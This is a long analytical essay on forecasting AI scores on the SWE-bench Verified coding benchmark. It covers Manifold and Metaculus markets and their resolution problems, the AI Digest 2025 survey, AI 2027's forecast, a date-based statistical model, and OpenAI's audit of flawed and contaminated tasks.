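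Suppose a Yes share costs 0.10 when the market is about Full and would cost 0.60 if it were about Verified. Switching to Verified would gain someone with 100 Yes shares 50 units. Someone with 100 No shares would lose 50, even if they had correctly worked out that many of Full's tasks were close to impossible. Their opinions on which benchmark is better will mostly depend on which shares they own.

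The result of a vote also depends on how votes are counted. With one vote per person, a trader with a single share has as much say as one with a thousand, and anyone can buy a share to vote. Because the creator's proposal would take effect unless a majority objected, people who never saw the comment could have helped the Yes side by not objecting. If objections needed a majority of all 16 traders, nine would have had to object. Restricting the vote to No holders gives the decision to the people with the most to lose, who would presumably keep Full every time.

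Traders can profit from the ambiguity even without a vote. A commenter on Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* describes people who notice an unclear rule and bet on whichever side would pay more instead of asking for clarification. If the creator rules against them, they demand N/A. In the autumn of 2024, someone could have bought cheap Yes shares, argued that SWE-bench Verified scores should count, and asked for their money back if the creator chose the full SWE-bench.

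The person who resolves a market may also have a stake in it. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a much larger market with 341 traders, also left. A moderator, dreev, asked the traders whether the market should follow another market's definition of artificial general intelligence, and disclosed a heavy bet on No. Several traders objected to the proposed definition, and one asked why the criteria should change because the creator had left. Another opposed resolving the market N/A because that could take back profits people had made years earlier.

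Much less was at stake in the SWE-bench market, where the most successful trader made 41 units of play money and new accounts started with 1,000. Still, the creator had the simpler option of leaving the old market on Full and opening a second one on Verified, where nobody held shares yet. Other people on Manifold soon opened markets with "Verified" in the title.

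## Metaculus questions on 75, 90 and 97.5 per cent, open until the 2060s

Soon after OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, Metaculus had questions about it, including three on when AI models would reach 75%, 90% and 97.5%. Their closing dates ran from 2060 to 2062. Models passed the first two thresholds after about 13 and 18 months. Metaculus annulled the third question within seven weeks, when the best scores were still around 50%.

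| Threshold | Opened | Closing date | Forecasters | Last known forecast | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16 August 2024 | 31 December 2060 | 9 | Median 29 July 2025 | September 2025 at the latest |
| 90% | 27 September 2024 | 31 December 2061 | 15 | Median 7 January 2026 | April 2026 |
| 97.5% | 27 September 2024 | 31 December 2062 | 1 | "49% chance" | Not by September 2026, on Vals AI's tests |

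With so few forecasters, one or two people could move a median by months. The question about 80% of competition-level coding problems had 141.

The questions belong to *David Mathers' Community* (2024), a Metaculus page for questions about AI, global catastrophic risks and effective altruism. David Mathers, who set it up, is a professional forecaster and a researcher at the consultancy Arb Research. Metaculus was then trying out communities run by volunteers, who could publish a question within minutes and resolve it "at will". Their questions stayed out of the site's main feed by default, which helps explain the low turnout. The 75% question also opened eight days before Metaculus publicized the experiment in christian's *Experimenting With Metaculus Communities* (2024).

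### When models reached 75%

By February 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) was 29 July 2025. The interquartile range was 23 February 2025 to 28 September 2026.

By developers' own figures, the event came about two months after the median. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026) compiles Anthropic's announcements, including successive scores of 74.5% and 77.2%. LLM Stats' *SWE-bench Verified (Agentic Coding)* attributes the second score to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Princeton HAL's leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified Mini* dates that model to September 2025.

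GPT-5 had come within a tenth of a point of 75% in August, solving about 357 of the 477 tasks that OpenAI ran. To reach 75% of the full 500, it would have needed to solve 18 of the 23 tasks that OpenAI left out, a slightly higher rate than on the rest.

Other sources give other dates. In the tests by Vals AI, which use a minimal scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 70.0%. The first models to pass 75% there were Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from November 2025, with 76.4% each. The main leaderboard on the SWE-bench website also accepts systems that make several attempts and review them. One of those could have passed 75% before September, and a resolver would then have had to decide whether it counts as a "model".

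A change in the test can also move the date. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and token limits and re-ran key models, whose scores rose significantly. If an old model crosses a threshold that way, a resolver has to choose between its release date and the date of the new run.

The median looks good on any of these readings, but some of that was luck. In February 2025, about a quarter of the probability was on dates before the 23rd of that month, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that month, scored only 63.7%. Without that quarter, the median would be the old 62.5th percentile, which falls between July 2025 and September 2026, probably around the end of 2025. The forecasters who hadn't updated pulled the median earlier, which brought it closer to what happened.

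The forecast gave a 7.8% probability to dates before 14 August 2024, two days before the question opened. Forecasters can hardly have believed that a model had already reached 75%, since GPT-4o scored 33.2% at the time. The likely cause is the 36-year range of dates. Metaculus forecasters enter their forecasts as smooth curves. Three quarters of the probability lay in the first 6% of the range, and a curve so close to the edge easily extends past it. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advise authors to choose a range that is wide enough to hold the answer "but no wider".

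### Adding "Verified" to the title

The 75% question originally referred only to "SWE-Bench", and someone later added "Edit: Verified version" to the title. The two later questions already had "Verified Version" in their titles, so the curator had probably noticed the ambiguity by 27 September 2024.

An edit like this keeps the earlier forecasts but applies them to a different event. Suppose one forecaster thought the question was about SWE-bench Full, where the best agent had just reached 20%, and gave a median of 2030. Another thought it was about Verified and gave mid-2025. After the edit, a model reaches 75% on Verified in September 2025. The first forecaster now appears to be off by more than four years, though their forecast may have been sensible for SWE-bench Full.

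Metaculus acknowledges this problem in its general rules. Editing an open question can harm some people's scores if it significantly changes the meaning, so the site mostly limits edits to fixing questions that opened recently or have conflicting criteria, and to adding details that leave the meaning much the same. In its guidelines for authors, Metaculus calls changes after opening "highly discouraged" and says they are typically noted in the question and its comments. The label in the title at least showed returning forecasters that something had changed.

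How serious this edit was depends on the original resolution criteria. The question opened three days after Verified came out, so the criteria may have named Verified from the start. If so, the edit made the title match the criteria, as Metaculus asks in its checklist for approving questions. If the criteria said only "SWE-bench", the edit ruled out Full, which is much harder.

The median suggests most forecasters had Verified in mind by February 2025. A July 2025 date for Full would have required scores to rise from 20% to 75% in under a year.

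Forecasters on Metaculus can protect themselves from an edit more easily than traders on Manifold. A switch like the one proposed in the 2024 Manifold market changes the value of shares that traders already hold. A Metaculus forecaster who sees an edit can enter a new forecast or withdraw the old one at no charge. The old forecast still counts for the time it stood, so forecasters who never check the question again lose the most.

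The edit affected at most nine people here, and their scores didn't count towards the site's main leaderboards. On a question with 141 forecasters, dozens might have missed such an edit and lost points they cared about. The community prediction would also have misled readers for a while, because it would have mixed answers about two benchmarks.

The distortion could last longer on a question with few forecasters, though. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so old ones soon matter little if many new ones arrive, but a small question may get few new forecasts, and each old one is a large share of the total. If three of nine people never updated their forecasts, a third of the forecasts would still be answers to the original question.

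### When models reached 90%

The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) was at one point a date in September 2025. That month, the question was still open, the best Claude score was 77.2%, and the median had moved to 7 January 2026. Forecasters therefore expected a rise of almost 13 points in about four months.

Progress was slower than that at first. On 24 November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) reported that the model scored 80.9% on Verified, ahead of its rivals. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, gained only about half a point. Keenable gives the newer model's score as 81.42%, averaged over 25 trials with a modified prompt. Extrapolating from those two results would have put 90% years away.

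Then Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated 7 April 2026, exactly three months after the median. The score was about 12.5 points above that of Opus 4.6, a larger gain than Claude models had made over the previous nine months. Questions about 85% and 90% would probably have had the same answer, because Claude scores went from below 85% to above 90% in one step.

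Vals AI has no result for Mythos Preview. Ten other models score above 90% in its tests, including Claude Fable 5, whose scores R&D World reported in June. A question that required an independent test might therefore have resolved about two months later.

OpenAI had abandoned SWE-bench Verified six weeks before the Mythos Preview result, but its objections didn't change the question's terms. The title mentions a score, and 93.9% is above 90% even if the score was contaminated.

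### Were the two questions resolved?

It is unclear whether anyone has entered an answer for either question. The 75% question was still unresolved when last seen in February 2025, as was the 90% question in September 2025.

These questions could easily have been forgotten. Mathers' page lists an end date for the community of 19 July 2025, two months before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and more than 35 years before the first closing date. That may have been a formality, but according to the page, queries about resolution criteria might never get an answer, and people are asked not to refer them to the site's administrators. On an ordinary Metaculus question, forecasters can alert the administrators if a resolution is overdue.

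A late resolution wouldn't change the answers, because Metaculus resolves a "when" question to the date on which the criteria were met. By the developers' figures, the 75% question should resolve to a date no later than September 2025 and the 90% question to 7 April 2026. Until the questions are resolved, their pages will show forecasts for events that have already happened.

### Why the 97.5% question was annulled

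Metaculus' *When will models hit 97.5% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) opened on the same day as the 90% question. Its one forecaster gave it a "49% chance", and it was annulled on 12 November 2024, after 46 days.

A percentage doesn't answer a question that begins with "when". Metaculus normally shows a median date and a range for such questions, including another from the same community, Metaculus' *When Will an AI be Amongst the Best Forecasters on Metaculus* (2024). Annulment doesn't seem to explain the percentages, because Metaculus' *How many people will step down of OpenAI's Executives or Board*, an annulled question about a number, still shows a probability distribution over possible numbers.

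Someone most likely chose the yes/no format by mistake. The 49% may have been a guess about whether a model would reach 97.5% by the end of 2062, or the forecaster may have moved the slider slightly from the middle without knowing what the number meant.

In that form, the question would presumably have resolved Yes once a model reached 97.5%, but "When will models hit 97.5%" gives no condition for a No. The 2062 closing date doesn't supply one by itself, because Metaculus requires authors to write any deadline into the text of the question. If the text had no deadline, the question could only have resolved Yes or been annulled, and forecasters would have had good reason to say 99%.

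Annulment suits a mistake of this kind. Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, and as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question is faulty or one of its assumptions has failed. It doesn't score forecasts in either case. The alternative, rewriting the question to ask for a date, would also have lost the single forecast, because a 49% chance can't be converted into a forecast of a date.

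Saturation is not a plausible reason, because in November 2024 the agent from Neubig and Wang had just reached 53% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's public criticism of the benchmark came 15 months later.

A correctly formatted version might well still be open. A model needs to solve 488 of the 500 tasks to reach 97.5%, and Claude Opus 5, which led Vals AI's list in September 2026, solved 485.

Faulty tasks don't seem to put those last three out of reach. Vals AI groups the tasks by how long they would take a person, and Claude Opus 5 solved all but four (90%) of the 42 tasks in the one-to-four-hour group. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 42, so between them the two models have solved at least 489 tasks, or 97.8%, though they may have remembered some of the fixes from their training data. Newer models may have passed 97.5%, but Vals AI no longer tests them on Verified, so the evidence would have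 to come from a developer or another tester.

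## Forecasts of SWE-bench Verified for 2025

The long-dated Metaculus questions asked when models would reach a given score. In late 2024 AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, instead asked forecasters to predict the best score on SWE-bench Verified by 31 December 2025. AI companies were still reporting scores on the benchmark at that date, so the organizers could resolve the question. The best score was lower than most forecasters had expected.

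### The AI Digest survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 55.0% when the survey opened. While it was running, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 with a score of 71.7%. The median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 88%, and the actual best score was 80.9%, from Claude Opus 4.5.

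The organizers didn't count o3's score of 71.7%, because they accepted only one attempt per task and Binksmith and colleagues describe that score as the best of five attempts. Under the organizers' rules, the record at the end of 2024 was about 62%. Many respondents probably started from 71.7%, though. Of the 413 people in the survey's final ranking, 275 forecast after the o3 announcement, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worked on the survey with AI Digest. Others reasoned from 55%, because the organizers took several weeks to update the reference figures shown to respondents.

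The respondents, whom AI Digest found mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, were unusually confident about AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. This confidence does not easily explain why their SWE-bench Verified forecasts were too high, because their median forecasts for the survey's other four benchmarks were too low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
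|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing GitHub issues | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

The figures come from Epoch AI's January 2026 analysis of the survey. RE-Bench scores can exceed 1, the level of a strong reference solution. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better overall than those who expected them sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

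Strong forecasters also overestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, came third in the survey but overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had entered her answers about a week before the o3 announcement, so it can't explain her overestimates. Jonas Vollmer of AI Futures Project came tenth. SWE-bench Verified was his worst question relative to other forecasters, and he too had expected faster progress.

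### Why scores stopped near 80%

Some respondents explained their forecasts by arguing that reasoning models were well suited to SWE-bench tasks and that laboratories were working hard to raise this score. Anthropic often lists its SWE-bench score first when it announces a model. Other respondents pointed to the usual S-shaped path of benchmark scores, which rise slowly at first, then steeply until they near saturation. They put saturation at around 90%, so a forecast of 88% implied that the climb would be almost over by December.

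Epoch AI found these arguments broadly right and the result "slightly puzzling". Faulty tasks alone did not seem to explain it, because an error rate of 5 to 10% would still have allowed scores of at least 90%. In Epoch AI's own tests, 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model, including a fair number that the best single model missed.

To reach the median forecast of 88%, one model would have had to solve more tasks, with one attempt at each, than the 87% that all the models in Epoch AI's tests had solved between them. But 87% was a low estimate of what was possible, because Epoch AI hadn't yet upgraded its scaffold.

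The remaining tasks weren't necessarily very hard for a person, either. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) had criticized the benchmark for focusing on simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

The two remaining explanations were that models were still too weak for some of the tasks and that the result was due to chance. Epoch AI didn't try to choose between them, and it didn't think forecasters as a group should change their views much because of the result.

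Later scores support that advice. Fourteen weeks after the survey's deadline, Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9%. Contamination may have raised that score, but the benchmark itself did not limit scores to 81%. If AI Digest had set the deadline at the end of April 2026, the median forecast of 88% would have been about six points too low.

### Copies on Metaculus and Manifold

Several versions of the question appeared on forecasting sites, with different participants and different endings.

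| Version | Participants | Forecast | Source for the answer | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | 421 | Median 88% | AI Digest's organizers | 80.9% |
| Metaculus, survey community | 5 at one point | Median 79.8%, later 81.8% | Presumably AI Digest | No result by June 2026 |
| Metaculus, Harvard group | 10 | Median 94.2% | Unclear | Awaiting a result when last seen |
| Manifold, play money | 51 | 59% on a score of 75–85% | AI Digest | Still trading when last seen |
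| Manifold, cash | 15 | 58% on a score of 85% or more | AI Digest | Settled at market prices, 12 February 2025 |

The Metaculus question *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* belongs to a community named after the survey. When the question had five forecasters, half of the probability lay between 74.5% and 85.4%. In June 2026 the page still showed a "latest estimate" of 81.8% and no result, although AI Digest had published the answer months earlier. The delay doesn't seem specific to SWE-bench. In July 2026, another question from the same community, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, also showed an estimate (82.6%) instead of a result. Probably nobody was maintaining these questions.

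The version from Harvard's AI Safety Student Team had the same title. Metaculus accepted forecasts on it only from 9 to 17 February 2025, so forecasters couldn't update them as the year went on. They put half of the probability between 90.5% and 96.9%, well above the eventual score of 80.9%. The other Metaculus version reached a median within a point of that score, though some of its accuracy may reflect later information. The Harvard question was due to resolve on 1 January 2026, but the page may have last been checked before then, so it isn't clear whether anyone has resolved it.

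Manifold's play-money version divided the possible scores into six ranges, and traders bought shares in each. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* names AI Digest as the resolution source and copies the survey's rules in some detail:

- Scaffolds and other aids count if they give the AI no systematic unfair advantage over a human programmer. For example, the AI can't look things up on the internet if the human couldn't.
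- Choosing the best of several answers by running the hidden tests doesn't count.
- The computing for a task must not cost more than paying a person to do it equally well.
- If contamination has raised a score substantially, the resolver will adjust or disqualify it.

The last rule would have been hard to apply because it doesn't specify how to work out how many points of a model's score came from memorization, or who would produce the evidence. AI Digest entered Anthropic's reported score of 80.9% without adjusting it. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark came too late to affect the answer.

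At some point before the market closed, traders gave a 59% chance to the 75–85% score range and a 31% chance to the 85–90% range. With AI Digest as the source, the 75–85% range should win.

Manifold ran the cash version under the same title, in a programme that let people trade for real prizes. When it closed the programme in early 2025, it let markets due to close before 3 March continue and settled longer ones at their current prices. On 13 February, it settled *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, a cash market on RE-Bench, at its current price.

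Settling at market prices means that each share pays its current probability. A share in the 75–85% range, which turned out to contain the score, paid 0.24 instead of 1, while a share in the 90–100% range paid 0.29 instead of nothing. Someone who had bought the second share for 0.20 would have profited from a wrong prediction. Traders had exchanged only 314 units, and one complained that people could bet only pennies, so a small purchase shortly before the settlement could have changed everyone's payout.

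In the same week, traders in the cash market put a 29% probability on a score above 90%, while the Harvard group put more than 75% on it. Both groups were small and had the same information, so a reader who saw only one forecast would have had a very different idea of what forecasters believed than a reader who saw only the other.

A separate Manifold market on the top score of 2025 was to resolve based on laboratories' announcements instead of AI Digest. Its 17 traders at one point gave a 54% chance to a score between 85% and 95%, and Manifold displayed an expected score of 85.4%. Two of its ranges were "70 - 84%" and "85% - 95%", so no range covered a score of 84.5%. If nobody reported a new score in 2025, the market would resolve to the last one from 2024.

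### The persuasion question that became N/A

AI Digest's survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI's own risk ratings would rise by the end of 2025. It asked about each of the four areas of risk in OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, which rated models as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI replaced that framework in April 2025, so the question referred to a rating system that was no longer in use.

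| Area | Rating needed for a Yes | Median probability | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | Yes, before the framework changed |
| Model autonomy | Medium | 65% | Yes, before the framework changed |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | High | 30% | Yes, after the framework changed |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | N/A |

The first two questions were safe because OpenAI's Deep Research and o3-mini had already reached the medium level. The new framework had no persuasion category. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion risks in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and investigating misuse.

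AI Digest resolved the persuasion question as N/A after OpenAI stopped measuring persuasion, so nobody gained or lost. In *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the question is whether OpenAI will have reported an AI system with a score of "High or higher on Persuasion" by the end of the year. That wording could have supported a No, since OpenAI couldn't report a high score without measuring persuasion. But a No would have rewarded everyone who gave a low probability, whatever their reason, even though OpenAI no longer measured what they were forecasting.

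The question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats was harder to decide. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve it as ambiguous too, because the new framework covered only biological and chemical capabilities. By January 2026 OpenAI had raised its biological rating to high, and the survey listed the question as Yes. The organizers seem to have accepted the new category as close enough to the old one. In effect they made a substitution for this question, since the new framework still had a high level for biological and chemical capability, and annulled the persuasion question, for which it had no substitute.

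The organizers were never in this position with SWE-bench Verified during 2025. People disagreed about which scores should count, but companies kept publishing scores, and the 500 tasks stayed the same.

### AI 2027's forecast of 85%

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project on 3 April 2025, describes month by month how AI could surpass humans at every task. In a footnote, it forecasts that "mid-2025 agents will score 85% on SWEBench-Verified". It doesn't appoint anyone to resolve the forecast, define "mid-2025" or say whether a system could make several attempts.

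*Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, written in July 2025, checks the forecast and puts the best score at about 65% when the scenario appeared and 75% three and a half months later. A co-author of the scenario replied that "mid 2025" had meant the end of August, but conceded that they had never made this clear. The co-author mostly agreed with the criticism and didn't expect the extra weeks to change its direction.

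One commenter expected the scenario's forecast to miss narrowly. Successive Claude Sonnet models had scored 33.4%, 49.0%, 62.3% and 72.7% between June 2024 and May 2025, a rise of about 3.5 points a month. Continuing that trend would have given about 83% by the end of August. The scenario's forecasts for 2025 and 2026 used a similar method, relying heavily on straight-line trends, according to the text that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Scores soon fell below the trend, with Claude Opus 4.1 reaching 74.5% and GPT-5 reaching 74.9% in August.

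In October, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gave a more favourable verdict, calling the forecast accurate but slightly late. It counts scores of 80% for Claude Opus 4.1 in August and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. These higher scores used parallel computing, in which the model makes several attempts and a separate scoring model picks one. Commenters objected that the extra attempts might cost more than a human programmer, and that the scoring model might work only on projects like those in SWE-bench.

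AI Digest's rules don't clearly exclude such scores, because the scoring model doesn't see the hidden tests. If the cost was low enough, 82% might have been a better answer to the survey than 80.9%. The choice wouldn't have mattered on Manifold, where both scores are in the same range.

How AI 2027's forecast fared depends heavily on which scores count. For each reading, the next table compares the rise needed to reach 85% with the actual rise by the summer of 2025.

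| Scores counted | At or before publication | Summer 2025 | Share of the predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's own grading | 72% | 74.5% | 19% |
| Public leaderboard | 65.4% | 75.2% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet with parallel attempts | 70.3% | 80.2% | 67% |

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, is the harshest grading and calls progress on SWE-bench Verified "surprisingly slow". Its starting point of 72% is probably o3's score from December 2024, which Dean and Lifland, two of the scenario's authors, had helped to exclude from the AI Digest survey. If they had excluded it here too, the starting point would have been lower and the rise larger.

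By Anthropic's figures, no Claude model passed 85% until Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. That took about twelve months instead of the five in the scenario, so progress ran at roughly 40% of the predicted speed. Over all the scenario's quantitative forecasts, AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Its authors had described the scenario as somewhat faster than their median expectation, so 85% shouldn't be read as exactly their best guess.

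### A forecast from release dates

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model instead of judgement. It has two steps. The first predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date. The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. It works like a chess rating, in that a model gains points by beating strong opponents. The second step converts the rating into a benchmark score:

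Elo = a × date + b

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c × Elo + d)))

The first line is straight, and Pimpale and colleagues fitted it only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. The second is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, which they fitted to all the models they had. The advantage of the extra step is that ratings were available for many more models than SWE-bench scores were, and they have no upper limit.

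To choose a forecasting method, the researchers tested six methods on past data from 38 models and six other benchmarks. They fitted each method to older models and checked its predictions for newer ones. For frontier models, the typical error was 12.5 percentage points when they predicted scores directly from dates, and 9.5 points when they predicted Elo from dates and then scores from Elo. A method that used a summary of other benchmark scores had a lower error of 8.2 points, but it needed data that was missing for many leading models.

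They then made two forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores for January 2026. The low forecast was for models in a simple scaffold with little tuning, and they fitted it to their own tests of 17 models. The high forecast also used the best results from public leaderboards. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
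|---|---|---|
| High effort, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| Low effort, January 2026 | 54% | 76.4% in Vals AI's tests |
| High effort, date of 90% | Around March 2026 | 7 April 2026 |

(The paper's list of contributions gives 85% and 55% for January instead of 87% and 54%, apparently from an earlier version of the calculation.)

The high forecast was almost identical to the survey's median and overshot by about six points, less than the method's typical error on past data. The forecast date for reaching 90% was only about a month early, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The date was close partly by luck, because the fitted curve rose gently from 87% in January to 90% in March, while actual scores stayed near 81% and then jumped by more than 12 points.

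The low forecast was much worse. Vals AI's minimal scaffold differs from the one Pimpale and colleagues used, but that probably doesn't explain a difference of 22 points. They had expected the choice of scaffold to be worth 33 points in January 2026, but for Claude Opus 4.5, the difference between Anthropic's figure and Vals AI's was 4.5 points. By then models could do much of the planning and checking that had previously required a specialized scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because they didn't account for reasoning models, and they were right about the low one.

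The curve also allowed scores to reach 100%. The RE-Bench forecast used a maximum based on estimates of the best achievable result, but the SWE-bench Verified forecast made no allowance for faulty tasks. A lower maximum would have flattened the curve earlier and probably brought the January forecast closer to 80.9%. It would also have delayed the forecast date for reaching 90%, or ruled out that score if the maximum was below 90%.

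### Forecasting the faulty tasks

One trader on the play-money market saw this difficulty early. The trader thought a score of 75% was already within reach without new models, and that further gains depended on "how correct this benchmark is". By the trader's estimate, the best score would probably end above 90% if about 3% of the tasks were faulty, and below 90% if 7% were.

A simple formula gives the same result. Let f be the share of faulty tasks, p the share of sound tasks that a model solves, and m the share of faulty tasks that it passes anyway, through luck or because it remembers the original fix:

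score = (1 − f) × p + f × m

A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones would score 92.2% if 3% of the tasks are faulty, and 88.4% if 7% are. Two forecasters who agree about the model but disagree about the share of faulty tasks would therefore choose different ranges on Manifold.

People who disagree about AI can also make the same forecast. One person might think the best model will solve 90% of the sound tasks and that 3% of all tasks are faulty, while another thinks it will solve 97% of the sound tasks but that 10% of all tasks are faulty. Both should forecast a score of 87.3%. If that is the score, both get full credit, and the result doesn't show which of them was right about the model.

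Contamination makes this harder to work out. If the second forecaster also expects the model to remember the fixes for half of the faulty tasks, their forecast rises to 92.3%. The Harvard group's median of 94.2% was near the top of the range that Epoch AI's error estimate allows. Defending it would have required believing that AI would improve quickly and that either very few tasks were faulty or models would pass many of the faulty ones.

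Faulty tasks matter less when scores are further from the maximum. If a model solves 30% of the sound tasks, raising the faulty share from 3% to 10% lowers its score by 2.1 points, compared with 6.7 points for a model that solves 95%. Past scores already include the effect of the faulty tasks, so a forecaster who extends the trend over a short period doesn't need to know how many there are.

Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024) had a median forecast of 30.9% and resolved at 29.4%. This accuracy is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because forecasters could update until the end of December 2024. A quarter of the probability lay below 29.44%, almost exactly the final score, which suggests that many forecasters already knew the record and expected only a small improvement.

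The 2025 result was low enough that faulty tasks probably weren't the main reason forecasters were wrong. But it leaves considerable doubt about how well Claude Opus 4.5 did on the sound tasks. Assuming the model passed none of the faulty tasks, it solved 83% of the sound ones if 3% of all tasks were faulty, and 90% if 10% were.

A question about rank avoids most of the problem of faulty tasks, because every laboratory faces the same ones. Manifold's *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025* asked which company would report the highest score in a press release, so traders didn't need to know whether the practical maximum was 90% or 97%. It resolved to Anthropic on 31 January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 was three points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, according to *SWE-Bench Progression Timeline*. The ranking could still be wrong if one company's models had memorized more of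 the fixes than another's, or if its scaffold was better.

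## The 95 per cent market and the audit of SWE-bench Verified

To reach the threshold in Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher*, a system can fail at most 25 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit that found serious flaws in about 82 tasks. A system that failed all of those would score at most about 84%, yet several models scored above 95% that summer.

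### The market's rules and prices

The market has eight possible answers, one for each year from 2025 to 2032. It resolves to the year in which a fully automated AI system first records an average accuracy of at least 95%, with no limit on computing. One of two kinds of evidence must confirm the score:

- a peer-reviewed paper on arXiv, a website where researchers post their papers
- an official entry on the public SWE-bench leaderboard, for which the rules suggest the SWE-bench website, Princeton's HAL leaderboard "or another credible source"

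If no system has met the criteria by 1 January 2033, the market resolves N/A, so a trader who thought faulty tasks made 95% impossible had no "never" answer to buy. The prices apply only if some system meets the criteria by the end of 2032.

| Year | Price on 13 December 2025 | Price on 9 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4% | 1.2% |
| 2026 | 41% | 82% |
| 2027 | 23% | 7% |
| 2028 to 2032 | 32% | 9.4% |

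Very few people set these prices. Manifold listed five traders in December and eight in May, by which time they had exchanged about 1,500 units of play money. Between those dates, the audit should have lowered the price of 2026, because it gave traders a reason to doubt that any system would reach 95%. Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% in April, five or six tasks short of the threshold, should then have raised it. The price may have dropped after the audit and recovered, but by May the traders clearly didn't regard the flawed tasks as a barrier.

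The market was still open on 9 May, when it was last seen, and its closing date had moved from 31 December to 2028. It isn't clear whether anyone has resolved it since.

### How OpenAI audited the tasks

The best published score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers separately reviewed each task. If one of them reported a problem, another team checked it.

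OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for things the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |

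One narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for a diagram-drawing feature to read type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The human programmer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The name does not appear in the issue, so a working solution that uses a different name fails before the tests check what it does.

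A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has wide tests. The original pull request fixed three problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that one and failed the tests because of the other two.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that o3 had trouble solving. The other 362 tasks may have unfair tests too, but o3 solved them consistently, so those tests didn't stop it, though it may have passed them from memory.

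### Evidence that models had seen the solutions

OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes the remark that Django may have added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", apparently based on training data from a later version of Django.

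To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the issue, the human fix and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to elicit any knowledge of the task from the other model. A judge model rated each answer for contamination, from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the strong cases in case GPT-5's questions had given away the solution.

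All three models reproduced details of some tasks or fixes, though the published examples aren't equally convincing:

- GPT-5.2 received part of an issue about Django making an unnecessary database query when a username is missing. It wrote the same new condition as the human fix, including a check for a missing password, which the hint hadn't mentioned.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier. It produced details of the issue and the fix, including the exact pattern that Django now uses to check usernames.
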